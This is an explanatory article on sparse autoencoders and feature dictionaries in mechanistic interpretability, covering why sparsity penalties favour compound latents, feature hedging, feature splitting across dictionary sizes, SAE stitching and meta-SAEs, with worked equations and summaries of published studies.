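# Non-compositional feature dictionaries: how every feature can be labelled correctly while the algorithm stays unexplained

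## What a feature dictionary is and what makes it compositional

A feature dictionary is a list of directions in the internal state of a neural network, chosen so that a sum of a few of them approximately reproduces that state on any input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, build these dictionaries because the raw state is a long vector of numbers that nobody can read directly. They then label each direction in plain language, such as "text in Arabic script". They hope that someone who knows the labels can follow what the network does.

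How far that works depends on what the dictionary's entries stand for. An entry can stand for a part that appears in many combinations (blue, square) or for one particular combination (blue square). Both kinds of entry can have accurate labels.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, typically thousands of numbers long, and these vectors are called its activations. Each layer includes a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

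Reading neurons one at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short label fits such "polysemantic" neurons.

The alternative is to look for meaning in directions that cut across many neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector $x$ is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

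$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, the non-negative number $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ is a constant offset. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or uses. In an example from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), the sum for a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon might contain directions for tennis, each player, England and a decisive victory. The sum is linear in the features, but the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes. The hypothesis has exceptions (*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, 2024), but most dictionary methods start from it.

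A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has far more than a few thousand features to represent. The proposed explanation, superposition, is that the network uses more directions than it has dimensions by letting them be almost, but not exactly, orthogonal. This causes interference, since one active feature then looks like slight activity in others. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely present, the network represented more of them, using directions that were not orthogonal, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere.

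Recovering the features from $x$ is harder than combining them, because when there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights $f_i$ add up to the same $x$. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain that the usual way to choose one set is to assume sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input. They also distinguish the claim that a network encodes features linearly from the claim that a linear readout can recover them, which people often confuse. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, their formulas (with the unknown constants set to one) give a requirement of about 920 dimensions for a nonlinear decoder and about 20,000 for a linear one. A typical transformer layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two.

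### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a network with one hidden layer that researchers train to copy activations while keeping most of its hidden units at zero. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the result:

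$$\hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each hidden unit is either inactive (zero) or active (positive). The hidden units are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than there are dimensions in $x$. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

Much of the literature also calls these hidden units "features". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, reserve "feature" for a concept that the network itself operates on and use "latent" for a direction that the SAE has learned, which may or may not encode such a concept. The distinction is useful because researchers disagree about whether latents match features.

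Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The squared error penalises bad reconstructions. The other term penalises the sum of all the latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the number of latents active on a token, averaged over many tokens. L0 is a count and has no useful gradient, so training uses the sum of activations instead. "TopK" SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

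Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer and used them to train dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents. The loss does not depend on what the network does with $x$ afterwards. They saw this as an advantage because they could then use each latent's downstream effects as an independent check.

A transcoder has the same architecture but is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed it in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* so that the sparse network could replace the MLP's computation rather than only describe the vector at one point.

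### How latents get their labels

After training, a latent has an index and a pair of weight vectors but no name. To name it, someone collects passages of text that activate it and looks for what they have in common.

A person can interpret the features. Bricken and colleagues had a member of their team rate 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because polysemantic neurons often seem to have a single meaning if you look only at their strongest activations. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis.

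Rating millions of latents by hand is impractical. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 instead. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. Then, using only that explanation, it predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Most scored poorly, and a little over 1,000 reached 0.8. When Bricken and colleagues ran a similar procedure with Claude, their SAE's latents scored significantly better than neurons did.

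Later pipelines made labelling cheap. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B label each latent from forty passages of 32 tokens, at an estimated cost of $200 for a million latents. They treat a label as a binary classifier and test whether a scoring model can use it to tell passages on which the latent fires from passages on which it does not. The scorer judges whole passages in a variant called detection, while in fuzzing it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones on which the latent fires.

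The choice of passages affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that using only examples from the top of the activation range gave clear labels that missed the latent's weaker activity, while sampling evenly across the range sometimes gave labels too vague to be useful. The score therefore reflects the explainer's method as well as the latent, which is why *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) criticises the procedure as an indirect measurement. A high score still shows that the label predicts when the latent fires on text the explainer did not see.

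### Forty latents or ten thousand

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses coloured shapes to show two ways of encoding the same inputs. One code has a unit for every pair of colour and shape, so a blue square activates the blue-square unit. The other has a unit for each colour and a unit for each shape, so a blue square activates the blue unit and the square unit. Every unit in both codes has a single clear meaning, but only the second code reuses units across combinations, so that the blue unit responds to every blue shape.

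The gap becomes very large with more attributes. A four-digit code, for example, has four attributes, one per position, each with ten possible values. A dictionary of reusable latents needs one latent for each value of each attribute, such as "7 in the first position", which makes $4 \times 10 = 40$. A dictionary that gives every combination its own latent needs $10^4 = 10{,}000$. With a fifth digit, the reusable dictionary grows to 50 latents and the other to 100,000.

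A dictionary is compositional if its latents combine by fixed rules, so that latents already learned also describe unseen combinations. For an SAE, the rule is addition. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) formalizes this by giving every concept a vector and treating a composite input as the sum of the vectors of its active concepts. Suppose the training data contain 9,000 of the 10,000 codes. The forty latents already cover the missing 1,000, provided that each digit has occurred in each position, whereas the dictionary of whole codes has no entries for them and cannot derive any.

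Compound latents such as "blue square" or "the code 7302" make a dictionary larger but can shorten its descriptions. Peng and colleagues distinguish the size of a dictionary from its description length, the number of entries needed to describe one input. A four-digit code can be described with forty reusable latents, four of them active at a time, or with ten thousand compound latents, one active at a time. The SAE loss penalises the activity of latents but not their number, which is one reason sparsity can favour "red triangle" over "red" and "triangle", as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes. Compound latents can lose this advantage when their parts occur separately. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". When a tree appears alone, the description has to be "sidewalktree"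 plus "nosidewalk", which is no shorter than having the two ordinary words.

Real dictionaries can fall between these extremes. Bolik and colleagues tested how compositional they are with phrases like "yellow shovel". If latents simply add up, the latents that fire on "shovel" should stay on when the word "yellow" precedes it, and some latents for yellow should join them. Sufficiently wide SAEs came close to this on synthetic data with known features. On real language models, over 200 chains of adjectives before a noun, latents for the noun dropped out as the chain grew. The network itself may account for some of this, since a transformer mixes earlier words into its vector for the noun, and the result need not be the sum of "shovel" and "yellow". A TopK SAE cannot pass the test because its number of active latents is fixed, so a new one can turn on only if another turns off.

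### Three questions about the same dictionary

When someone presents a labelled dictionary as an explanation of a network, we should ask whether each label is right, whether each latent is a unit that the network uses, and whether the latents together explain the computation. Bricken and colleagues listed much the same three requirements for a good decomposition. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

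Label scores measure whether the labels are right, but they give little information about how the network uses the features. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods. It might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and the label "periods" fits both. Finding out which requires an intervention. When Bricken and colleagues switched off their latent for Arabic script, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse, and when they held it at its maximum, the model generated Arabic text. This is decent evidence that the network uses something close to the latent's direction.

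Not every latent with a sensible label has such support. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many of the latents that fire most often closely track single neurons of the MLP. Those latents reappeared in a second training run from a different random start, and they matched the way the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. Most of the other latents did neither, although they represented many interpretable concepts, so a good label doesn't establish whether the network uses a latent. In a transcoder with about a million latents, about 22,000 had a close counterpart in a second training run. Failing to recur doesn't prove that the network makes no use of a latent, because the latent might still overlap with something real in the network.

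It is even harder to tell whether the latents jointly explain the computation. Bricken and colleagues called this the question they were "least able to answer". Their best measure was to replace the true activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which kept 79% of the benefit that the MLP brings to the model's predictions. This test measures how much information the reconstruction preserves, but it does not show the steps by which the network turns that information into an output.

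Knowing what each latent does separately is not enough either. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed many different subsets of the 16 most active latents on a prompt and checked whether each subset's effect equalled the sum of the individual effects. The sum was often close, and closer than for random rotations of the same directions, which counts in favour of SAEs, but some interaction remained in all 57 settings they tried. When they combined latents to steer a model on a hard question-answering benchmark, adding the individual effects ranked the combinations less accurately (rank correlation 0.59) than also including interactions between pairs (0.78). Even if the effects added perfectly, this would describe how latents combine on each prompt separately, without giving a rule that holds across prompts.

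Every label in a dictionary can be right while the latents together do not explain how the network computes. For example, if a network outputs the sum of the digits in the four-digit codes described earlier, a transcoder with one latent per code could reproduce its output without error. The latent for 7302 fires only on that code and writes the answer 12. All 10,000 labels are exactly right, but a reader who worked through them would have a complete table of answers with no description of addition. With forty reusable latents, "7 in the first position" contributes 7 to the total in every code that contains it, so the latents show how the network adds the digits. A detection test would give the labels of both dictionaries perfect scores, since it checks each latent only against its own firing.

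## Why a sparsity penalty rewards compound features

A latent for "blue square" can reduce the activity that the SAE loss penalises without adding reconstruction error. Whether the SAE learns such compound latents depends on how many features are active at once, how often they occur together, and how many latents the dictionary has.

### One active latent instead of two

Suppose a network represents coloured shapes, with a separate direction for each of three colours and three shapes. Its activation for a blue square is the sum of the blue and square directions. A dictionary with one latent per colour and one per shape has six latents and reconstructs every input with two active, so its L0 is 2. A dictionary with one latent per combination of colour and shape has nine latents and reconstructs every input just as well with one active, so its L0 is 1.

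The usual training penalty is the sum of activations (the L1 norm), and it gives the same ranking. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let the activation be $x = a + b$. Two separate latents each have an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2. A compound latent points halfway between them. Training normally holds every decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could evade the penalty with long directions and tiny activations. The compound direction is therefore $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and

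$$x = a + b = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The compound latent needs an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which is 29% less than 2.

This is an instance of a general bound. If unit-length directions reconstruct $x$ exactly, the triangle inequality gives

$$\sum_i f_i \;\ge\; \Big\|\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\| = \|x\|$$

with equality when a single latent points straight along $x$. If the number of latents were unlimited, the cheapest dictionary would have one latent for every direction in which an activation ever points. The saving also grows with the number of parts, since $k$ perpendicular features of equal strength cost $k$ separately and $\sqrt{k}$ as a compound. For the four-digit codes described earlier, that is 4 against 2.

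Even with only one layer, the encoder can compute the conjunction. The blue-square latent can add the blue and square components of the activation and subtract 1 through its bias. Up to a constant factor, the result is 1 for a blue square, 0 for a blue circle or a red square, and −1 for a red circle. The ReLU then turns the −1 into 0.

### When compound latents cost more

In the example, exactly one colour and one form are present at a time. Now suppose that features come in two independent groups, with $k_1$ active in one group and $k_2$ in the other. Separate latents have an L0 of $k_1 + k_2$. If there is a compound latent for every pair, and each fires whenever both of its parts are present, then L0 is $k_1 k_2$. The difference is

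$$k_1 k_2 - (k_1 + k_2) = (k_1 - 1)(k_2 - 1) - 1$$

which is negative only when one of the groups has a single active feature.

| Active in group one | Active in group two | L0, separate latents | L0, compound latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The last row is a published counterexample to the idea that SAEs always learn compounds, from the discussion under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from Apollo Research. Each of the two groups has nine features, three of them active at a time, so an SAE could learn either 81 compound latents with an L0 of 9 or 18 separate latents with an L0 of 6. The Apollo researchers expect a well-tuned SAE to learn the 18.

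That conclusion depends on counting active latents. If every feature has strength 1, the nine active compounds each need an activation of $\sqrt{2}/3$, so their total L1 penalty is $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$, compared with 6 for the six separate latents. The example therefore applies to SAEs that limit the number of active latents, such as TopK SAEs, but not necessarily to those trained with an L1 penalty. It also assumes that a compound latent fires on every input that contains both of its parts. Three compounds could reconstruct the input if each used a different feature from each group, but then the other six would be off even though the input fits their labels.

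Language commonly has groups of features in which one is active at a time. For example, every position in a text holds exactly one token, so a latent for one word in one kind of context can reduce L0 even when several features of the context are active.

### Dictionary size and frequent pairs

As with the four-digit codes, a compound scheme usually needs more latents. Two groups of $N$ features each need $2N$ latents if the features are represented separately, and $N^2$ if they are represented as compounds. But with two colours and two forms, both numbers are 4, so the compounds need no extra latents.

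A dictionary can also keep latents for separate features and add compounds only for the pairs that occur most often. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, describes a network with three features, two that are common and often occur together, and one that is rare. An SAE with three latents could learn all three features, or it could learn each common feature on its own, use the third latent for the two together, and leave out the rare feature.

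Whether a latent goes to the compound or to a rare feature depends on how often each occurs. Suppose every feature has strength 1 and the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is 0.1. Each time the common features occur together, separate latents incur a penalty of 0.2 and a compound about 0.14, so the compound lowers the loss by about 0.06. Each time the rare feature occurs without a latent, the squared error is 1 but a penalty of 0.1 is avoided, so the loss is 0.9 higher. The compound therefore gives a lower total loss if the joint occurrences are more than about fifteen times as common as the rare feature, and frequencies in natural text differ by far more than that.

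Changing the sparsity penalty or the dictionary size may not solve the problem. A smaller $\lambda$ weakens the incentive to form compounds, but Till notes that it also weakens the pressure towards sparse latents with one meaning each. A larger dictionary has room for the rare feature, but also for more compounds. If the two common features occur together at varying strengths, a latent that points halfway between them fits only some cases, and extra latents can cover other proportions. The dictionary may then contain several latents for slightly different mixtures of these two features before it contains one for the rare feature. Till suspects that this explains much of the feature splitting seen in larger dictionaries.

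### Reconstruction error also mixes features

Keeping the dictionary too small to hold compounds causes a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on data containing two perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the latent matched the more common one. When the less common feature appeared only alongside the other, the latent's direction included both, with about a quarter as much weight on the less common one. When the features tended not to occur together, the weight on the less common one was negative.

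This mixing is called feature hedging. It comes from the squared error, which can be lower when one latent reconstructs two features imperfectly than when it reconstructs one perfectly and the other not at all. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing only when the features were positively correlated and each could still occur alone, because the mixed latent then fired on more inputs than a pure one. In the other cases, mixing did not make the latent fire more often, so the penalty had no effect on the mixing.

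To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. If an old latent had included part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. On Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, the effect was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tried, but it was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer. So making a dictionary smaller does not reliably give it reusable latents. A hedged latent mostly tracks one feature with a bit of another mixed in, so it is not quite a "blue square" latent.

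Allowing too few active latents has a similar effect, even when the dictionary has a latent for every feature. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives an example with two perpendicular features of strength 1, $a$ and $b$, two latents, and a limit of one active latent. Feature $a$ occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. A dictionary with one latent per feature misses a feature whenever both are present, so its expected squared error is 0.4. Tilting the first latent towards $b$, in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4, lowers the error to about 0.15. The error falls to zero with one latent for $a$ and a fully compound latent for $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$.

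They also prove a more general result for perpendicular features and a TopK SAE that has no biases and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. Take the correct dictionary and tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. The expected error then changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j]$$

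Here $P$ is the probability that latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present but the limit keeps latent $j$ off, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features on those inputs. The rate is negative whenever $P$ is above zero, so gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. The theorem predicts mixing even for uncorrelated features, but these did not mix in the experiments. This may be because the SAEs in the experiments were of a different type and had biases, which can supply the average contribution of a missing feature. In the experiments, the sign of the correlation determined the sign of the mixing.

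In a larger simulation with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. At an L0 of 5 every latent was mixed, and at 18 some were mixed but many were still correct. The squared error at an L0 of 5 was 2.73 for the trained SAE and 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and by that measure the trained SAE would rank above the dictionary of true features.

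Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average cosine similarity between decoder directions, which should rise when many latents contain some of the same feature. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the similarity rose sharply as L0 fell below roughly 200. Small sets of latents were also best at detecting labelled concepts near that L0. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 under 100. This is reasonable evidence that many SAEs are too sparse, but it doesn't establish a correct value, because some of the similarity curves are nearly flat over a wide range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong settings.

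### A toy test with known features

Synthetic data let researchers check a dictionary against known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in such tests. That figure alone does not show that compound latents caused the low recovery.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested for compounds directly. Their data had two groups of two features, which we can call two colours and two shapes. Every input contained one colour and one shape, all four combinations were equally common, and the feature strengths ranged from 0 to 1. They trained a toy network to compress the four feature strengths into two dimensions and recover them. The network put the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite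 ends of a perpendicular axis. They then trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the two-dimensional activations, using a range of learning rates and penalty strengths.

In one version of the data, the colour and the shape always had equal strength. All five SAEs trained at the main setting learned diagonal directions that combined a colour with a shape, and only one found any original features. In the other version, the two strengths varied independently. The SAEs learned the compounds more cleanly at almost every setting, although the authors had expected the change to make them less prominent. A few runs found original features, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss with compounds.

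They also tried adding a penalty on the cosine similarity between latents, as Till had proposed, but it did not help. The four diagonal directions are the four original directions rotated by 45 degrees, so the angles between them are the same and both sets incur the same penalty.

### Does the data determine the right features?

One reader of the post objected that the SAEs' solution was not a mistake. The SAEs were trained only on points in a plane, which can be described with many pairs of perpendicular axes. The experimenters chose the colour and shape axes, and nothing in the training data identified them. Four latents along the diagonals describe the plane just as completely.

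Another commenter argued that the diagonals suit the data better. When the colour and the shape have equal strength $A$, every point lies on a diagonal, and its activations sum to $2A$ with the original directions and $\sqrt{2}A$ with a diagonal one. For independent strengths, the commenter argued that the data vary most along the diagonals. That can't be right if the points fill a square evenly, because the variance is then the same in every direction. The L1 penalty is still slightly lower for the diagonals. If the square runs from −1 to 1 on each axis, the average sum of activations is 1 for the original directions and $\tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{2} \approx 0.94$ for the diagonals. Both descriptions generally need two active latents, so the diagonals' advantage here comes from the L1 penalty and not from a lower L0.

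Anders accepted the criticism of the equal-strength data and wrote that the true features there "are not the ones that I wanted them to be". He later said that two sets of features, with one feature in each set active at a time, were probably not the best way to study the problem. But he did not agree that any complete set of directions is good enough. He argued that an SAE trained on a language model might learn separate features for "the" in contexts A, B and C, and he did not know how to recover a general feature for "the" from those, if the model has one.

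A further experiment partly avoids the objection. Anders and colleagues trained SAEs on data in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature, so that most points lay on the original axes. More of the SAEs found the original features, but not reliably. The failures probably happened because training got stuck, not because of the sparsity penalty. If the toy network stores the features as before, the average sum of activations is about 0.63 for the original directions and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the penalty favours the original directions. Till had noticed a similar training problem in the equal-strength experiment, where few of the SAEs reached the exact diagonals that would have minimised their loss.

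The experiment therefore shows that SAEs can learn compounds when the loss favours them, and sometimes when it doesn't. It is weak evidence about large dictionaries because, with two features in each group, it has only as many combinations as features. The paper predicts that SAEs will recover the separate features once the groups are large and each combination is rare. It expresses less confidence about pairs that almost always occur together.

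### The network may use the compounds itself

Even a dictionary with the lowest possible loss might not match the network. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* considers a layer that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers might read colour and shape separately, in which case an SAE with four compound latents has missed the features the network uses. But they might respond to each object as a unit, and then the compound latents are correct. The activations can be identical in both cases, so an SAE trained on them would learn the same latents.

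The problem remains even when separate latents are sparser. In the example with two groups of nine features, the network could still use the 81 compounds because they make some later computation easier. A lower L0 shows that a description needs fewer active latents, but not that the network uses that description. The post defines a model's features as those that make its whole causal graph as simple as possible, and identifying them requires information from more than one layer.

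A commenter doubted that the distinction matters much. If red squares and red circles are the only red things, their combined effect on later layers should equal the effect of red, so someone with only the compound latents could work out what red does. The authors replied that the same defence would work for individual neurons, which also contain all the information. In their view, working out the network's units from its later computations was supposed to be the dictionary's job. The reply is sound as a matter of explanation, because adding up two red latents is easy but the work grows with the number of combinations.

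## Feature splitting in larger dictionaries

Researchers have to choose how many latents an SAE has, and nobody knows the right number in advance. They can study the choice by training dictionaries of several sizes on the same activations and comparing them. They often find feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary and divide its inputs among them.

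### From one base64 latent to many

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported feature splitting in their dictionaries for a one-layer transformer. One example involved base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

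In the middle dictionary, one base64 latent fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. They predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to further digits. This is probably because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a group of digits is usually something else. The remaining latent seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It fired on base64 strings that decode to ASCII, the standard code for plain English text. Nobody was looking for a distinction between kinds of base64, so this is a decent argument for training larger dictionaries.

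Latents can merge as well as split as dictionaries grow, so they do not always form a tree. Bricken and colleagues found some latents for technical writing that did both from one dictionary size to the next. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem". A dictionary of 16,384 latents had one for "the" in text about machine learning, which raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier".

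### Finer features or compounds

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features". On this view, the network stores similar features in similar directions because they have similar effects on its output, and a small dictionary covers each cluster of them with one blurred latent. If so, a small dictionary is a summary of a large one, and the exact size matters less than it seems.

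The sparsity incentive suggests a different explanation, that a latent for "the" in machine-learning text could be a compound of "the" and "machine learning" that adds no information. Both explanations predict Bricken and colleagues' observation that latents for a token or a context in small dictionaries often become latents for one token in one context in larger ones.

The differences in predicted words don't show that the network has a separate feature here either. In a one-layer transformer, a latent's direct effect on next-token scores is roughly a linear function of its decoder direction. If that direction is the sum of a "the" direction and a "machine learning" direction, its effect is roughly the sum of their effects. The "the" direction raises the scores of nouns and the "machine learning" direction raises the scores of the field's vocabulary, so both raise the score of "dataset".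 To show that there is a separate feature, someone would have to find an effect that the sum does not account for. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls for a causal test of whether split latents in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, have distinct roles. The review identifies no study that establishes such roles for the splitting reported in that model.

Splitting can lower the loss even when the data contain no finer structure. The review describes an artificial distribution on which 1,000 randomly constructed latents have a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best two-latent dictionary. This is probably because, with so many latents, at least one points in nearly the same direction as any given activation.

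Splitting also doesn't show that the network lacks a general representation of base64. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies" because it models activations as sparse sums of parts. The general latent can therefore disappear from the dictionary even if the network represents both the general concept and its special cases.

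### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents between them. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to) at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Each SAE was twice as large as the last, from 768 to 98,304 latents, and their L0 ranged from 35 to 44.

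The basic operation, called SAE stitching, is to take one latent from the larger SAE, add its contribution to the smaller SAE's reconstruction, and measure the error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked and is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent is called a reconstruction latent, because the smaller SAE already represented that information and the stitched SAE now counts it twice.

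Testing every combination would take too much computation, so they sort latents by a shortcut. For latent $i$ of the larger SAE, with decoder direction $d_i$, they compute the cosine similarity with every decoder direction $d'_j$ of the smaller SAE. The latent counts as novel if even the best match falls below a threshold $\theta$:

$$\max_j \, \cos(d_i, d'_j) < \theta$$

They set $\theta$ by looking at how similarity related to the measured change in error. They chose 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for two of Google's published Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

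Reconstruction latents have to replace latents from the smaller SAE, because adding them would count the same information twice. Leask and colleagues linked a latent in the smaller SAE to one in the larger whenever their similarity exceeded the threshold, and then swapped each connected group as a whole. If one old latent is linked to three new ones, for example, the three replace it. By adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups, they went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four doublings.

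Larger dictionaries add new latents as well as splitting old ones. In the second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents (about 43%) had no close match in the smallest, and adding them to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them fired on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on the method, put the share of novel latents at 35%.

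Swapping in the reconstruction latents almost always lowered L0. The effect on reconstruction error is less clear, because the paper says in one place that the swaps improved reconstruction on average and in another that they generally worsened it. Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents of the smaller SAE at once, as one would expect of a compound such as "blue square".

The threshold can misclassify compound latents as novel. A compound of $k$ perpendicular parts of equal strength has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each part, which is 0.71 for two parts and 0.58 for three. A three-part compound would therefore count as novel for GPT-2 even if the smaller SAE had all three parts. Latents below the threshold did tend to reduce the error when inserted, so most of them probably weren't redundant, but the 43% figure may still be too high.

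### Taking latents apart with a meta-SAE

To look for compounds more directly, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. They call this a meta-SAE. It never sees text or activations. Its training data were the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, and it had to rebuild each of them from a stock of 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active on average:

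$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j g_{ij}\, m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$ and $g_{ij}$ is how strongly it activates on latent $i$. A language model labelled each meta-latent by describing what the latents that activated it had in common.

The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, which decomposes into several meta-latents, including ones for scientists, Germany and famous people. In an earlier post, Bart, Michael and Patrick, who co-wrote the paper, list the others as astronomy, electricity and energy, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposes into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. A latent for the Android operating system decomposes into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

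Leask and colleagues write that latents "often" decompose in this way, but they don't give a share. A share would be hard to interpret, because the training setup assigns about four meta-latents to the average latent whether or not it has real parts. The variance explained is more informative: the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. The other 45% could be more parts or whatever is specific to each latent. To test whether the decompositions made sense, Leask and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents the labels described. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%.

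The meta-latents closely resembled latents from ordinary SAEs of about the same size. Many had a similarity above 0.7 with some latent in the dictionary of 3,072, but not with any in the dictionary of 49,152 they came from. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from a smaller SAE and retraining the encoder made reconstruction only slightly worse. This supports the idea that large dictionaries contain combinations of what small ones already had.

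The two methods give less similar results for which latents share a part. Bart and colleagues linked two latents in the large dictionary if they shared a meta-latent. Separately, they linked two latents if both were similar to the same latent in the 3,072-latent dictionary. Only 29% of the links were the same.

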